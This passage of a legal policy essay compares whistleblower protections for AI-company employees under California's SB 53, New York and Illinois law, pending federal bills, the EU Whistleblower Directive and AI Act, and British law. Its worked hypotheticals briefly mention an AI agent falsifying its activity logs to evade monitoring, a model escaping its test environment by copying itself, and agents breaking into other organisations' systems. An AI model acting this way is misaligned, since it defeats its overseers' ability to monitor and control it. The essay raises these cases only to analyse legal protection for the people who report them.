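Some opponents thought even the narrow version went too far. *More on SB 53*, published before the bill passed, argued that it would act as a "layoff shield" by letting covered employees put their dismissals on hold with weak claims. It also predicted that the quarterly reports to directors would become evidence in lawsuits against the company, which would encourage careful paperwork rather than safety. Some companies may well respond that way, but a written record also makes it harder for directors to ignore a warning and later deny having received it, which is a good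 reason to require one.

Other critics worry more about what happens after someone reports a danger. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, object that the law relies on employees to risk their careers when it could have required companies to report specific dangers themselves. They also cite an AIWI survey in which no respondent was confident that the government would understand and act on their concerns. They don't give the sample size, but the finding points to a real problem. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if a company has broken no law.

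Ganz and Koch hope that California's Office of Emergency Services will use SB 53 to set detailed reporting requirements. This seems doubtful, because the law lets large developers write their own frameworks and gives the office no clear power to decide what their risk assessments contain. Ganz and Koch suggest, more practically, that the state hire people who understand AI, and they report that the Attorney General's office had begun to do so.

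### How SB 53 widens the older laws

SB 53's transparency rules may help more employees than its whistleblower sections do. Any employee can report a violation of those rules under section 1102.5, including a large developer's breach of its own safety framework. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees its whistleblower sections don't cover.

Frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Suppose a product engineer discovers that an AI agent has been falsifying its activity logs to avoid monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If the company has known for three weeks without reporting it, section 1102.5 protects her when she tells the state, even if she isn't on the safety team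 and nobody has been hurt.

These duties should also support a claim for dismissal against public policy, because they come from a statute and exist to protect the public, much like the air safety rules in *Green*. The part of SB 53 that protects reports of lawful dangers would be a weaker basis for such a claim. In *Jennings v. Marralle* (1994), the California Supreme Court refused to allow this kind of claim for age discrimination when the employer was too small to be covered by the statute banning it. A company could similarly argue that the legislature chose to protect reports of lawful dangers only when covered employees make them, and that a court should not extend the protection to other employees.

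### Four workers

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco is about to release a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Its safety framework permits the release, and the company has said nothing false about it.

If a safety researcher who ran the tests reports the results to her manager and the company fires her, SB 53 protects her because assessing catastrophic risk is her job, the potential harm is large enough, and her manager is a permitted recipient. The company's best reply would be that the model only repeats public information, which SB 53 excludes. She can answer by showing that the model corrected mistakes a novice following public sources would have made.

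A product engineer who designs the chat window reads the same results and reports them to the Attorney General. SB 53 does not protect her unless she has some responsibility for safety, and section 1102.5 does not protect her because the release is lawful. If the framework prohibited the release, the release would be unlawful and section 1102.5 would protect her. New York would protect her whether or not the framework prohibited the release, if she had first told a supervisor or an exception applied.

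The third worker is a freelancer whom the company pays to attack its models and find weaknesses. LawAI treats contractors as outside both California laws, but LawAI and Ganz and Koch think some contractors could argue that they are really employees. Section 2775 of the Labor Code supports that argument, because it generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless, among other things, her work falls outside the company's usual business. Testing AI models is part of an AI developer's usual business. The presumption has many exceptions, and it would not help someone who works for an independent evaluator such as METR. New York's law covers the freelancer whether or not she is an employee.

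The fourth worker is a safety researcher who finds that the model sometimes recommends fatal doses of common medicines. She thinks it could kill a dozen people, one at a time. SB 53 doesn't cover this risk because the number of deaths is below its threshold, they wouldn't come from one incident, and bad medical advice isn't one of the three listed causes. Unless the company is breaking some other law, it can legally fire her in California for the warning. New York law would very probably protect her, since it covers significant harm to even one person, according to LawAI.

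The real case of Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, is harder than any of these. He was very likely a covered employee, and he reportedly warned that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents, a recognised route to catastrophe. If he sued under SB 53, he would have to show that he reasonably believed either that the problem could hurt more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident, or that OpenAI was violating the act's transparency rules. The July attack on Hugging Face would help him show that the danger was not speculative. But SB 53 does not protect communications with METR, and he says OpenAI gave his as the reason for firing him. He would need to prove that his internal warnings also contributed to the decision.

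### Protection for evaluators

In September 2026, California also enacted a law that bars registered AI auditors from retaliating against their own employees for certain whistleblowing, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state has until January 2029 to set up the register. CalMatters' summary mentions no protection for an audit firm whose client cancels its contract because of a warning.

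### The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require frontier developers to publish their safety measures and report safety incidents. An earlier version would also have protected employees who became whistleblowers, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the state will instead rely on its existing whistleblower law to protect them.

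Copying SB 53's whistleblower sections into the RAISE Act would have added an anonymous channel and regular updates, but few new protections from retaliation, because section 740 already covers more people and more dangers than SB 53 does. The RAISE Act will still help by making more conduct illegal, so an employee who reports that her company failed to disclose an incident won't have to show that the failure was dangerous.

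Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the three states' laws as a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting. The general Illinois Whistleblower Act would cover many warnings from AI employees even without special rules for them. Since 2025 it has protected employees who tell a supervisor, a board member or a government agency about what they believe in good faith is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The researcher worried about fatal doses would therefore have a good claim in Illinois too.

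These broader laws mainly help people who work in New York or Illinois. A researcher in San Francisco can't normally rely on New York's law just because her employer has an office in Manhattan.

### New York's call for whistleblowers

On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct by AI developers (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Workers can send complaints through a confidential portal. According to Mondaq, the laws she could use in response include a state data security law, the federal law against computer hacking and, once it takes effect, the RAISE Act. In November she created a unit to enforce the state's AI laws.

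State officials have so far acted against AI companies mainly under older laws. In cases over harmful chatbots and AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems, attorneys general have generally used broad consumer protection statutes, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The February complaint that OpenAI had violated SB 53 concerned its safety framework, not its treatment of employees. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must send the legislature a yearly summary of reports from covered employees, but SB 53 does not require the summary to include how many of them suffered retaliation.

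The New York portal could mislead employees about their protection. An employee in New York who uses it without first telling a supervisor may lose the protection of section 740, unless an exception applies. A covered employee in California who uses it to report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law may also be unprotected, because New York's attorney general is not one of SB 53's permitted recipients. She would be safer reporting to California's attorney general first.

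## Bills in Congress for AI whistleblowers

An AI researcher who reports a danger that breaks no law has better protection in Manhattan or Chicago than in San Francisco. Congress could give researchers the same rights in all three cities. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill before Congress, would be the first federal statute written for people who report problems with AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it as S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 with two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, lead the House version, H.R. 3460, according to MeriTalk.

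### What S. 1792 would protect

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors in any job, even if their employer isn't an AI company. A hospital, for instance, could not fire a nurse for reporting that its diagnostic AI endangered patients. The bill defines AI very broadly, but excludes common products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors.

A worker could report any of the following, if she reasonably believed it was happening:

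1. an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system;
2. a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI;
3. a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

Under the security provision, an engineer who finds model weights on a badly protected server can report the problem without showing that anyone would be hurt. An engineer whose model could escape its test environment might also use this provision, if the model could copy itself to a computer where an outsider could take it.

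Few federal laws deal specifically with AI, but the second category includes general laws. In June 2026 President Trump asked frontier developers to voluntarily submit models for government review before releasing them to trusted partners, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If a developer takes part and knowingly gives officials false test results, it commits a federal crime, and the bill would protect an employee who reported it.

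She could tell a supervisor or anyone else at the company she reasonably believes has authority to investigate or fix the problem. That would normally include the compliance team, whose status under SB 53 is less certain. She could also go to the federal Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. The bill does not list journalists or independent evaluators, so it would not protect exchanges like those between Tomek Korbak and METR.

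No contract, company policy or condition of employment could waive or alter these rights, including by requiring arbitration first. A company that punished an employee for making a protected report therefore couldn't use a confidentiality agreement as a defence. Read literally, the ban would also void a release of claims that an employee signs on leaving. A company would probably argue that people must be able to settle claims that have already arisen, and a court might agree.

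### The failure to respond

Sayidali and colleagues describe the bill's defining feature as protection for employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger, the standard in the federal contractor laws. The bill's wording is narrower, because the employee must report a failure to respond to the danger. A month earlier, the same three researchers and a fourth had criticised that wording in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). They found no precedent for it in federal whistleblower law and warned that an employee might have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. Since the bill doesn't define an appropriate response, the company could defend almost anything it had done as appropriate.

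Suppose the San Francisco safety researcher from the earlier example tells her manager that a model sometimes recommends fatal doses of common medicines, and the manager releases it anyway. She then sends the test results to the Food and Drug Administration, and the company fires her. SB 53 does not protect her warning. S. 1792 very probably would, because she can name the medicines and doses, people could die, and her manager ignored the problem.

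Now suppose the company fires her an hour after she first tells her manager. The company can argue that she reported a danger but not a failure to respond to it, because nobody had time to respond. She might answer that the company had already failed by not testing for the problem. A court could accept that, but the bill should not leave it in doubt, since the first internal warning is often the most useful one.

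A similar problem arises if the company adds a line telling users to consult a doctor. The employee's reasonable belief that the line was inadequate should be enough to protect her, even if a judge later disagreed. Her burden is therefore lighter than Gitau and colleagues suggest, but she would still have to defend her opinion of the company's safeguards as well as her evidence of the danger. Their proposal to delete the reference to the company's response would solve both problems.

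The bill and SB 53 differ in other ways, and SB 53 is sometimes better for employees.

| | SB 53 | S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers protected | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Employers covered | Frontier developers | Almost any business |
| Minimum harm for a danger report | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | None, but the danger must be substantial and specific |
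| Company's response to the danger | Irrelevant | The employee must reasonably believe it was inadequate |
| A breach of SB 53's own rules | Covered | Covered only if it also fits one of the bill's three categories |
| Anonymous internal channel | Required at large developers | Not required |

Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to cover reports of violations of state AI laws. Without that change, an employee who reports only that her company broke its SB 53 safety framework would have to rely on California law for protection. They would also protect people who refuse to break the law or who help a colleague make a report. The bill already protects people who help with an official investigation.

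### The defence bill and the wider AI bills

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, also tried to add the protections to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill that Congress nearly always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) lists their amendment, SA 6115, on 24 June. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", a routine step that makes an amendment available for debate without scheduling a vote. The same day's list contains more than 200 amendments to the bill, so filing one did not indicate that the Senate would consider it.

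Sayidali and colleagues describe the protections in SA 6115 as nearly identical to those in S. 1792. They list coverage of contractors as one of its improvements, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors. The amendment's main advantage was that it was attached to the defence bill. The previous year's defence act had included provisions on AI, though they concerned its use by the military and intelligence agencies.

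The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, also includes whistleblower protections. According to Sayidali and colleagues, all three proposals use a reasonable-belief standard, protect both internal and external reports, and ban compulsory arbitration agreements signed before a dispute. They consider S. 1792 the strongest and are more reserved about the Great American AI Act than about the other two.

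The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) could help employees indirectly by creating federal duties for developers. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was revising it in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would expand safety incident reporting. It would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. A developer that hid a reportable incident would then be breaking federal law, so S. 1792 would protect an employee who reported the concealment.

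### Three gaps and their repairs

Sayidali and colleagues identify three gaps in the proposals. The first is that an unenforceable confidentiality agreement can still silence someone who doesn't know it is unenforceable or can't afford to find out in court. They cite a March 2026 Government Accountability Office report that found this effect. They propose copying SEC Rule 21F-17 and making it unlawful to impose such an agreement at all. Gitau and colleagues offer draft wording that would ban any agreement that "could reasonably be understood to prohibit or restrict" protected reports.

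A ban on silencing agreements also needs a public enforcer, as the SEC is for Rule 21F-17. S. 1792 lets an aggrieved worker bring a complaint, but someone who stayed silent because of a contract has no dismissal to complain about and may never learn that the contract was unlawful. Gitau and colleagues separately propose letting the Labor Department fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue per violation. If the ban carried the same penalty, a company with revenue of $20 billion would risk a fine of up to $200 million per violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

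The second gap is that the bill covers only people the company pays. This excludes unpaid academics and most staff of independent evaluators, although developers rely on both to test for dangers. A company can cut off a tester's access if they find something embarrassing. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting any person or organisation that a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

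Congress has had to make a similar correction before. Senators Grassley and Patrick Leahy complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress amended that law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries.

The proposed definition would cover an evaluator such as METR when it tests an unreleased model under an agreement, but not an independent researcher who tests a public chatbot without the company's permission and finds a danger. Sayidali and colleagues worry about these researchers, among others. Back pay would also do little for an unpaid tester, who would need an order restoring her access. The bill might allow such an order under its provision for "any other appropriate remedy".

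The third gap is equity. Gitau and colleagues, using self-reported data, put engineers' median pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Sayidali and colleagues want the bill to include a sentence stating that taking back equity is retaliation. The bill already forbids discrimination in "post-employment" terms, which seems broad enough to cover a company that cancels a former researcher's vested shares because of her report, but an express rule would spare her a long argument. The rule should cover exclusion from company share sales as well, which OpenAI also threatened.

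Gitau and colleagues raise a risk that none of these fixes addresses. Many AI researchers work in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so losing their job can force them to leave the country. They propose that the government let a whistleblower stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while her complaint is pending, if she can credibly show that retaliation has put her visa at risk. This help would have to come before the complaint is decided, because a favourable ruling is of limited use to someone who has already had to leave.

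### Preemption of state law

Federal law can displace state law (preemption), but S. 1792 has no clause on state law, so state whistleblower protections would very probably continue alongside it. The Supreme Court considered a similar question in *English v. General Electric* (1990). Vera English, a laboratory technician, said General Electric had punished her for reporting uranium contamination at a fuel plant, but she filed her federal complaint too late. The Court ruled unanimously that the federal nuclear whistleblower statute did not prevent her from suing under state law for emotional distress.

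A federal law regulating AI models could displace much more. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states". He was right that the order does not itself repeal any state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress displaces it or a court strikes it down.

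If Congress barred states from regulating frontier models, the ban would almost certainly override SB 53's duties on developers, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents. It might also override the act's whistleblower sections, because they apply only to frontier developers and depend on the act's definition of catastrophic risk. California could argue that these sections are ordinary employment law and belong to its Labor Code, but a broadly worded federal clause would defeat that argument.

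General whistleblower laws would be much safer because they apply to every industry. Section 1102.5 would still protect fewer AI employees in practice, because a company that broke its own safety framework would no longer be violating SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws would be weakened less because their protections don't depend on a violation, so the San Francisco researcher would lose the most protection.

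A coalition of whistleblower groups made a related argument in a December 2025 letter posted by Transparency International U.S. (2025), warning that preemption would eliminate safety standards that states had adopted in the absence of federal action. This is a good argument against a federal law that preempts the state rules without replacing them. It is weaker against one that imposes equivalent duties, because section 1102.5 also protects reports of federal violations.

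Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act would preempt only less stringent state AI laws, according to Politico's account. That is far better for employees than a general ban on such laws, but courts might struggle to decide which whistleblower law is less stringent. If Congress passed S. 1792's protections as part of such an act, California could argue that SB 53 is stricter because it requires an anonymous channel, while a developer could argue that it is weaker because it covers fewer workers. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding a sentence that preserves every state law protecting workers from retaliation.

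### The case against a federal law

The usual objection to AI whistleblower laws is that they endanger trade secrets. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that lawmakers must weigh this risk, but argues that S. 1792 safeguards trade secrets while protecting more people and more kinds of reports than California's law. The bill's list of recipients supports the claim about trade secrets, since an employee who sends them to a newspaper or a competitor gets no protection.

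The riskiest recipient of a whistleblower's report is an individual member of Congress, who can make information public with little legal risk. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. The Supreme Court later held that the Constitution protected him from prosecution for it. An AI company could reasonably fear that a senator would make its test results public in the same way. But existing whistleblower laws for listed companies and federal contractors already allow reports to members of Congress, and an employee can usually describe a danger without handing over the model's code.

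Trade secret law may leave employees with too little protection. S. 1792 covers only "lawful" acts, and the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies only to reports of a suspected violation of law. If the researcher gave the Food and Drug Administration secret details about a danger that broke no law, her company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and therefore not protected by the bill. Congress should extend the immunity to every report the bill protects.

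Gitau and colleagues would go further and protect some disclosures to the public. An employee could go to the press if official channels had failed, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believed that reporting officially would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. The first two conditions are sensible, but the third could cover almost everyone, given how little confidence AIWI's respondents had in the government. It would need a stricter test, such as evidence that officials had ignored a similar report.

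The bill lets employees report dangers to national security but sets no procedure for classified information. The word "lawful" means that an engineer who sent classified files to an official without clearance would get no protection. This addresses the fear of leaks, but she would have to work out which officials she may tell, and a mistake could be a crime. The bill could name an inspector general with the right clearance to receive such reports. Gitau and colleagues would exclude classified information from their rule on public disclosure.

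The concern that employees will use weak safety claims to delay their own dismissal applies to both S. 1792 and SB 53. Both address it by requiring the employee to have a reasonable belief and by letting the company win if it proves that it would have dismissed her anyway. The concern would be stronger if Congress adopted Gitau and colleagues' proposal to presume retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report.

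Some of the bill would overlap with existing law, such as Sarbanes-Oxley's protection for reports of fraud on investors. Such overlap is normal in federal whistleblower law. CITP Blog's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the bill as one of many whistleblower statutes for particular sectors, including nuclear power and airlines. The overlap would be a small burden on companies compared with the harm of leaving the researcher in the medicine example unprotected.

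A better objection is that the bill is too broad. It covers any federal violation "committed during" the use of AI, even if the AI had nothing to do with the harm. A warehouse worker who reported unpaid overtime might claim its protection because the company used AI to schedule shifts. Congress may want to protect that worker, but it should do so in a general whistleblower law. Limiting the category to violations that AI causes or helps to conceal would keep the bill focused on AI. By contrast, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, on Lawfare's *A Right to Warn*, saw no giveaway to industry in the bill and said that "at most" it does not go far enough.

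### Where the bills stand

S. 1792 went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions on the day Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it. The next month, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chair in support of the bill, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. BillTrack50 shows that a year after receiving the bill, the committee had taken no recorded action, though a seventh senator, the Democrat Elissa Slotkin, had signed on as a sponsor.

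In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Legal 500 reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending, so the attempt had failed. Legal 500 did not name an objector, and without a name or a stated reason, supporters cannot tell whether an amendment would satisfy the senator.

Broader negotiations on AI safety were also stuck. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had not agreed on a bill. Cruz said any committee work would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

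The defence bill remained the best chance of passing the protections in 2026. Congress had not settled its final text by 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues. Much of the late effort to add technology provisions concerned AI chip exports to China, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions, but SA 6115 had no comparable public backing.

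S. 1792, H.R. 3460 and the FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. They will choose the committee chairs, so they can schedule the hearings that S. 1792 never received. They will still need at least four Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and more to override a veto by Trump.

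Trahan may advance the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who had not accepted her changes. The whistleblower bill is more likely to keep support from both parties if it stays separate from that dispute. Reintroducing the whistleblower bill would also make it easy for Grassley and Coons to omit the words about the company's response from the new text.

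## Protection in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The law in the European Union and the United Kingdom forbids employers to punish staff for giving certain warnings, even if the company has made no promise against retaliation. EU law mainly protects reports of unlawful conduct. Since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which requires developers to manage the risks of their most advanced models. British law also protects warnings about dangers when no law has been broken.

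### The EU Whistleblower Directive

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets out what each member state's law must contain. It covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety, public health, consumer protection, privacy and network security. Conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule counts as a breach even if it complies with the wording. A person reporting a breach needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the Directive covers it. She can also report a breach that has not happened yet if it is very likely to.

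Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work can qualify for protection, including contractors, shareholders, unpaid trainees, job applicants, suppliers' staff and people who have left. The Directive also protects colleagues who help the whistleblower, and organisations the whistleblower works for. For example, it would be retaliation if a developer cancelled an outside evaluator's contract because one of the evaluator's employees had reported the developer to the authorities. The US laws and bills described so far mostly do not protect outside evaluators.

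Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within a further three months. Member states must encourage people to report internally first, but an employee may go straight to a public authority. New York's section 740, by comparison, normally requires an employee to tell a supervisor first.

An employee may also go public if she has already reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She may do so too if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, that an authority would probably not deal with the breach, or that reporting to it would expose her to retaliation. These rules come close to the fourth commitment in the Right to Warn letter, which no AI company has adopted in its published policy.

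### Proof, secrecy and waiver

Article 19 bans every form of retaliation, including threats, bad references, blacklisting and financial loss. Under Article 21(5), an employee who sues has to show only that she made a protected report and then suffered some harm. The court must presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves that it acted on "duly justified grounds". If a company demotes an engineer a month after she reports a breach, for example, it has to justify the demotion even if she has no evidence of her manager's motive.

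An employer with dated records of bad work can rebut the presumption, and member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

A whistleblower is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret if she reasonably believed that doing so was necessary to expose the breach. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. Article 24 prevents any contract or policy from waiving these rights, including arbitration agreements signed before a dispute. An exit agreement like the one OpenAI used until 2024 therefore could not stop a former employee in Paris from making a protected report.

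A national law that properly implements the Directive passes all four tests of a binding protection. But a directive binds governments, and an employee usually can't enforce it directly against a private company. She has to rely on her own country's law, and national laws vary. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for adopting its law late. German legislators had also removed compensation for distress from the bill during the final negotiations. According to Koivula and Koch's guide to the Directive for AI workers, a 2024 European Commission report found that several countries needed to improve their protection against retaliation.

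### How the AI Act came under the Directive

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, has applied the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act since 2 August 2026. The Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models began a year earlier, so employees who reported breaches of those duties during that year lacked clear protection. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the European Commission's warning that this included people who broke non-disclosure agreements.

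Before then, an employee could already rely on the Directive if the reported problem also concerned product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). AIWI argued that the Directive covered the whole AI Act because the Act is a product safety law. The Commission did not accept this, and it had the stronger argument because the Directive refers to specific acts listed in its annex. Someone who reported a breach of the AI Act in July 2026 and lost her job in September may still face this dispute, because protection requires that she had reasonable grounds, when she made the report, to think the Directive covered it.

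Article 87 matters because Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. In the United States, a company can often release a dangerous model without breaking any law. In the EU, releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons, without adequate safeguards, would probably be an infringement, and the Directive protects employees who report violations of law.

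The main gap concerns unreleased models. According to the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. An engineer who warned that an unreleased model could escape its test environment might have to argue that the company's risk management for its released models was also deficient, or rely on EU rules about network security.

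### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act against model developers, opened an online channel for whistleblowers on 24 November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can anonymously send documents in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Pingen reports that the office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days, tell the sender within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Three staff members receive all the reports, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI, which advised on the channel's policies, called it the first of its kind in the world.

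It is unclear how many people have used the European Commission's AI whistleblower tool. AI CERTs, a training company, reported in early 2026 that the Commission had released no usage figures, and the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page gives none either.

The Directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who report to national authorities, with one possible exception. The right to go public after three months without action depends on an earlier report to a "competent authority", which the Directive defines as a national one. An employee who has told only the AI Office might not have that right, so she would be safer also telling the national authority.

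The AI Office can at least act on what it learns. It can demand information from developers, test their models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). In late August 2026 it sent its first formal requests, some about safety and security (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff that summer. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code had called for an AI safety unit of 100.

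### Non-retaliation in the code of practice

That code is a voluntary document that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 8.3 of its safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, companies that sign "will promote a healthy risk culture". The measure's examples of indicators of such a culture include telling workers about the company's whistleblower protection policy every year and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks and reasonably believes it to be true.

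The examples are weaker than a promise because the final version joins them with "and/or", so a company could argue that it has a healthy culture without meeting every one. A draft from March 2025 had made non-retaliation a separate commitment. The chapter's drafters described whistleblower protection as a remaining gap in the law.

The code gains legal weight indirectly. Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that following the code fulfils its duty to manage systemic risks. If the office learns that the developer has fired three researchers for sending the office test results, it can reject that claim and demand other proof. It could fine the developer if the dismissals were part of a wider failure to assess or mitigate risks, but not merely for departing from the code, and the researchers would receive none of the money. Following the code doesn't rule out a fine either, since the European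 Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that companies that sign the code expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI, which has one of the weakest whistleblowing policies, signed only the safety chapter, but that chapter includes the measure on non-retaliation. Meta refused to sign any of the code because it thought the code restricted innovation, according to Euronews (2025), but it must still comply with the Act.

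A signatory's employees in the EU should rely on the Directive, which the code does not change. The code could matter more to a US employee who has no protection under EU law. If her company punished her for writing to the AI Office, she could report that to the office, though the office could not get her job back for her.

### British law and lawful dangers

The United Kingdom left the EU before the deadline for adopting the Directive and kept its own system. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblower protections to the Employment Rights Act 1996. Under section 43B of the 1996 act, a worker is protected if she reasonably believes that she is acting in the public interest and that her information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or harm, including that "the health or safety of any individual" has been, is being or is likely to be endangered. This ground applies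 even if nobody has broken a law, and danger to one person is enough, a far lower threshold than SB 53's.

The word "likely" in section 43B could leave some warnings about advanced AI unprotected. In *Kraus v Penna*, a case about a suspected breach of a legal duty, an appeal tribunal read it as "more probable than not". If a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a model will help someone kill thousands of people, her company could argue that she doesn't believe harm is likely. But section 43B requires only that people are likely to be endangered, and someone exposed to a 10% risk of death is already in danger. This second reading seems better, though an employee can't be certain that a tribunal would adopt it.

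Section 43B also covers breaches of foreign law. A researcher in London who tells her manager that the company has violated its SB 53 safety framework is reporting a breach of a legal obligation, even though that obligation comes from California law. But California's section 1102.5 doesn't protect a San Francisco employee who reports only a breach of the EU's AI Act.

Telling the employer or a lawyer is the simplest way to qualify for protection. An employee can also go to a "prescribed person", a public body the government has listed for a particular subject. The list has no dedicated AI regulator. By the end of 2025 the government had not added its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and would understand a technical warning better than most bodies on the list. The Health and Safety Executive may receive reports about dangers to the public from people's work, so reporting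 to it is probably legally safe, but its inspectors mostly deal with places like factories and building sites.

Reports to anyone else, including the press, must meet stricter conditions under section 43G. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, and must not be seeking personal gain. She must have told her employer or a prescribed person first, unless she reasonably fears retaliation or, in some cases, a cover-up. The disclosure must also be reasonable in all the circumstances. Section 43H relaxes the rule about earlier reports for "exceptionally serious" matters.

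These provisions could have helped Tomek Korbak if he had worked in London, because they can cover disclosures to an evaluator such as METR. A British tribunal would ask whether he had already raised his concerns internally and whether it was reasonable to share the information with an evaluator that OpenAI had invited. He would have had a serious argument, though OpenAI could have replied that he shared more than METR needed.

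Section 43J voids a term in an agreement with the employer, including an exit agreement, only to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. A former employee bound by a non-disparagement clause could write to the Health and Safety Executive about a dangerous model, but might still breach the clause by calling the company reckless on television.

### Proof and compensation in Britain

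Under British law, a dismissal is automatically unfair if whistleblowing was the main reason for it, and employees have this protection from their first day. Proving that reason is harder than under the EU Directive, because British law doesn't presume retaliation. The employee has to prove why she was dismissed unless she has worked long enough to claim ordinary unfair dismissal, currently two years, in which case the employer has to show its reason. For a demotion or other harm short of dismissal, the employer must prove its reason, and the worker wins if her disclosure had more than a trivial influence on the decision. An employee can therefore find it easier to win a claim over a lost bonus than over a dismissal.

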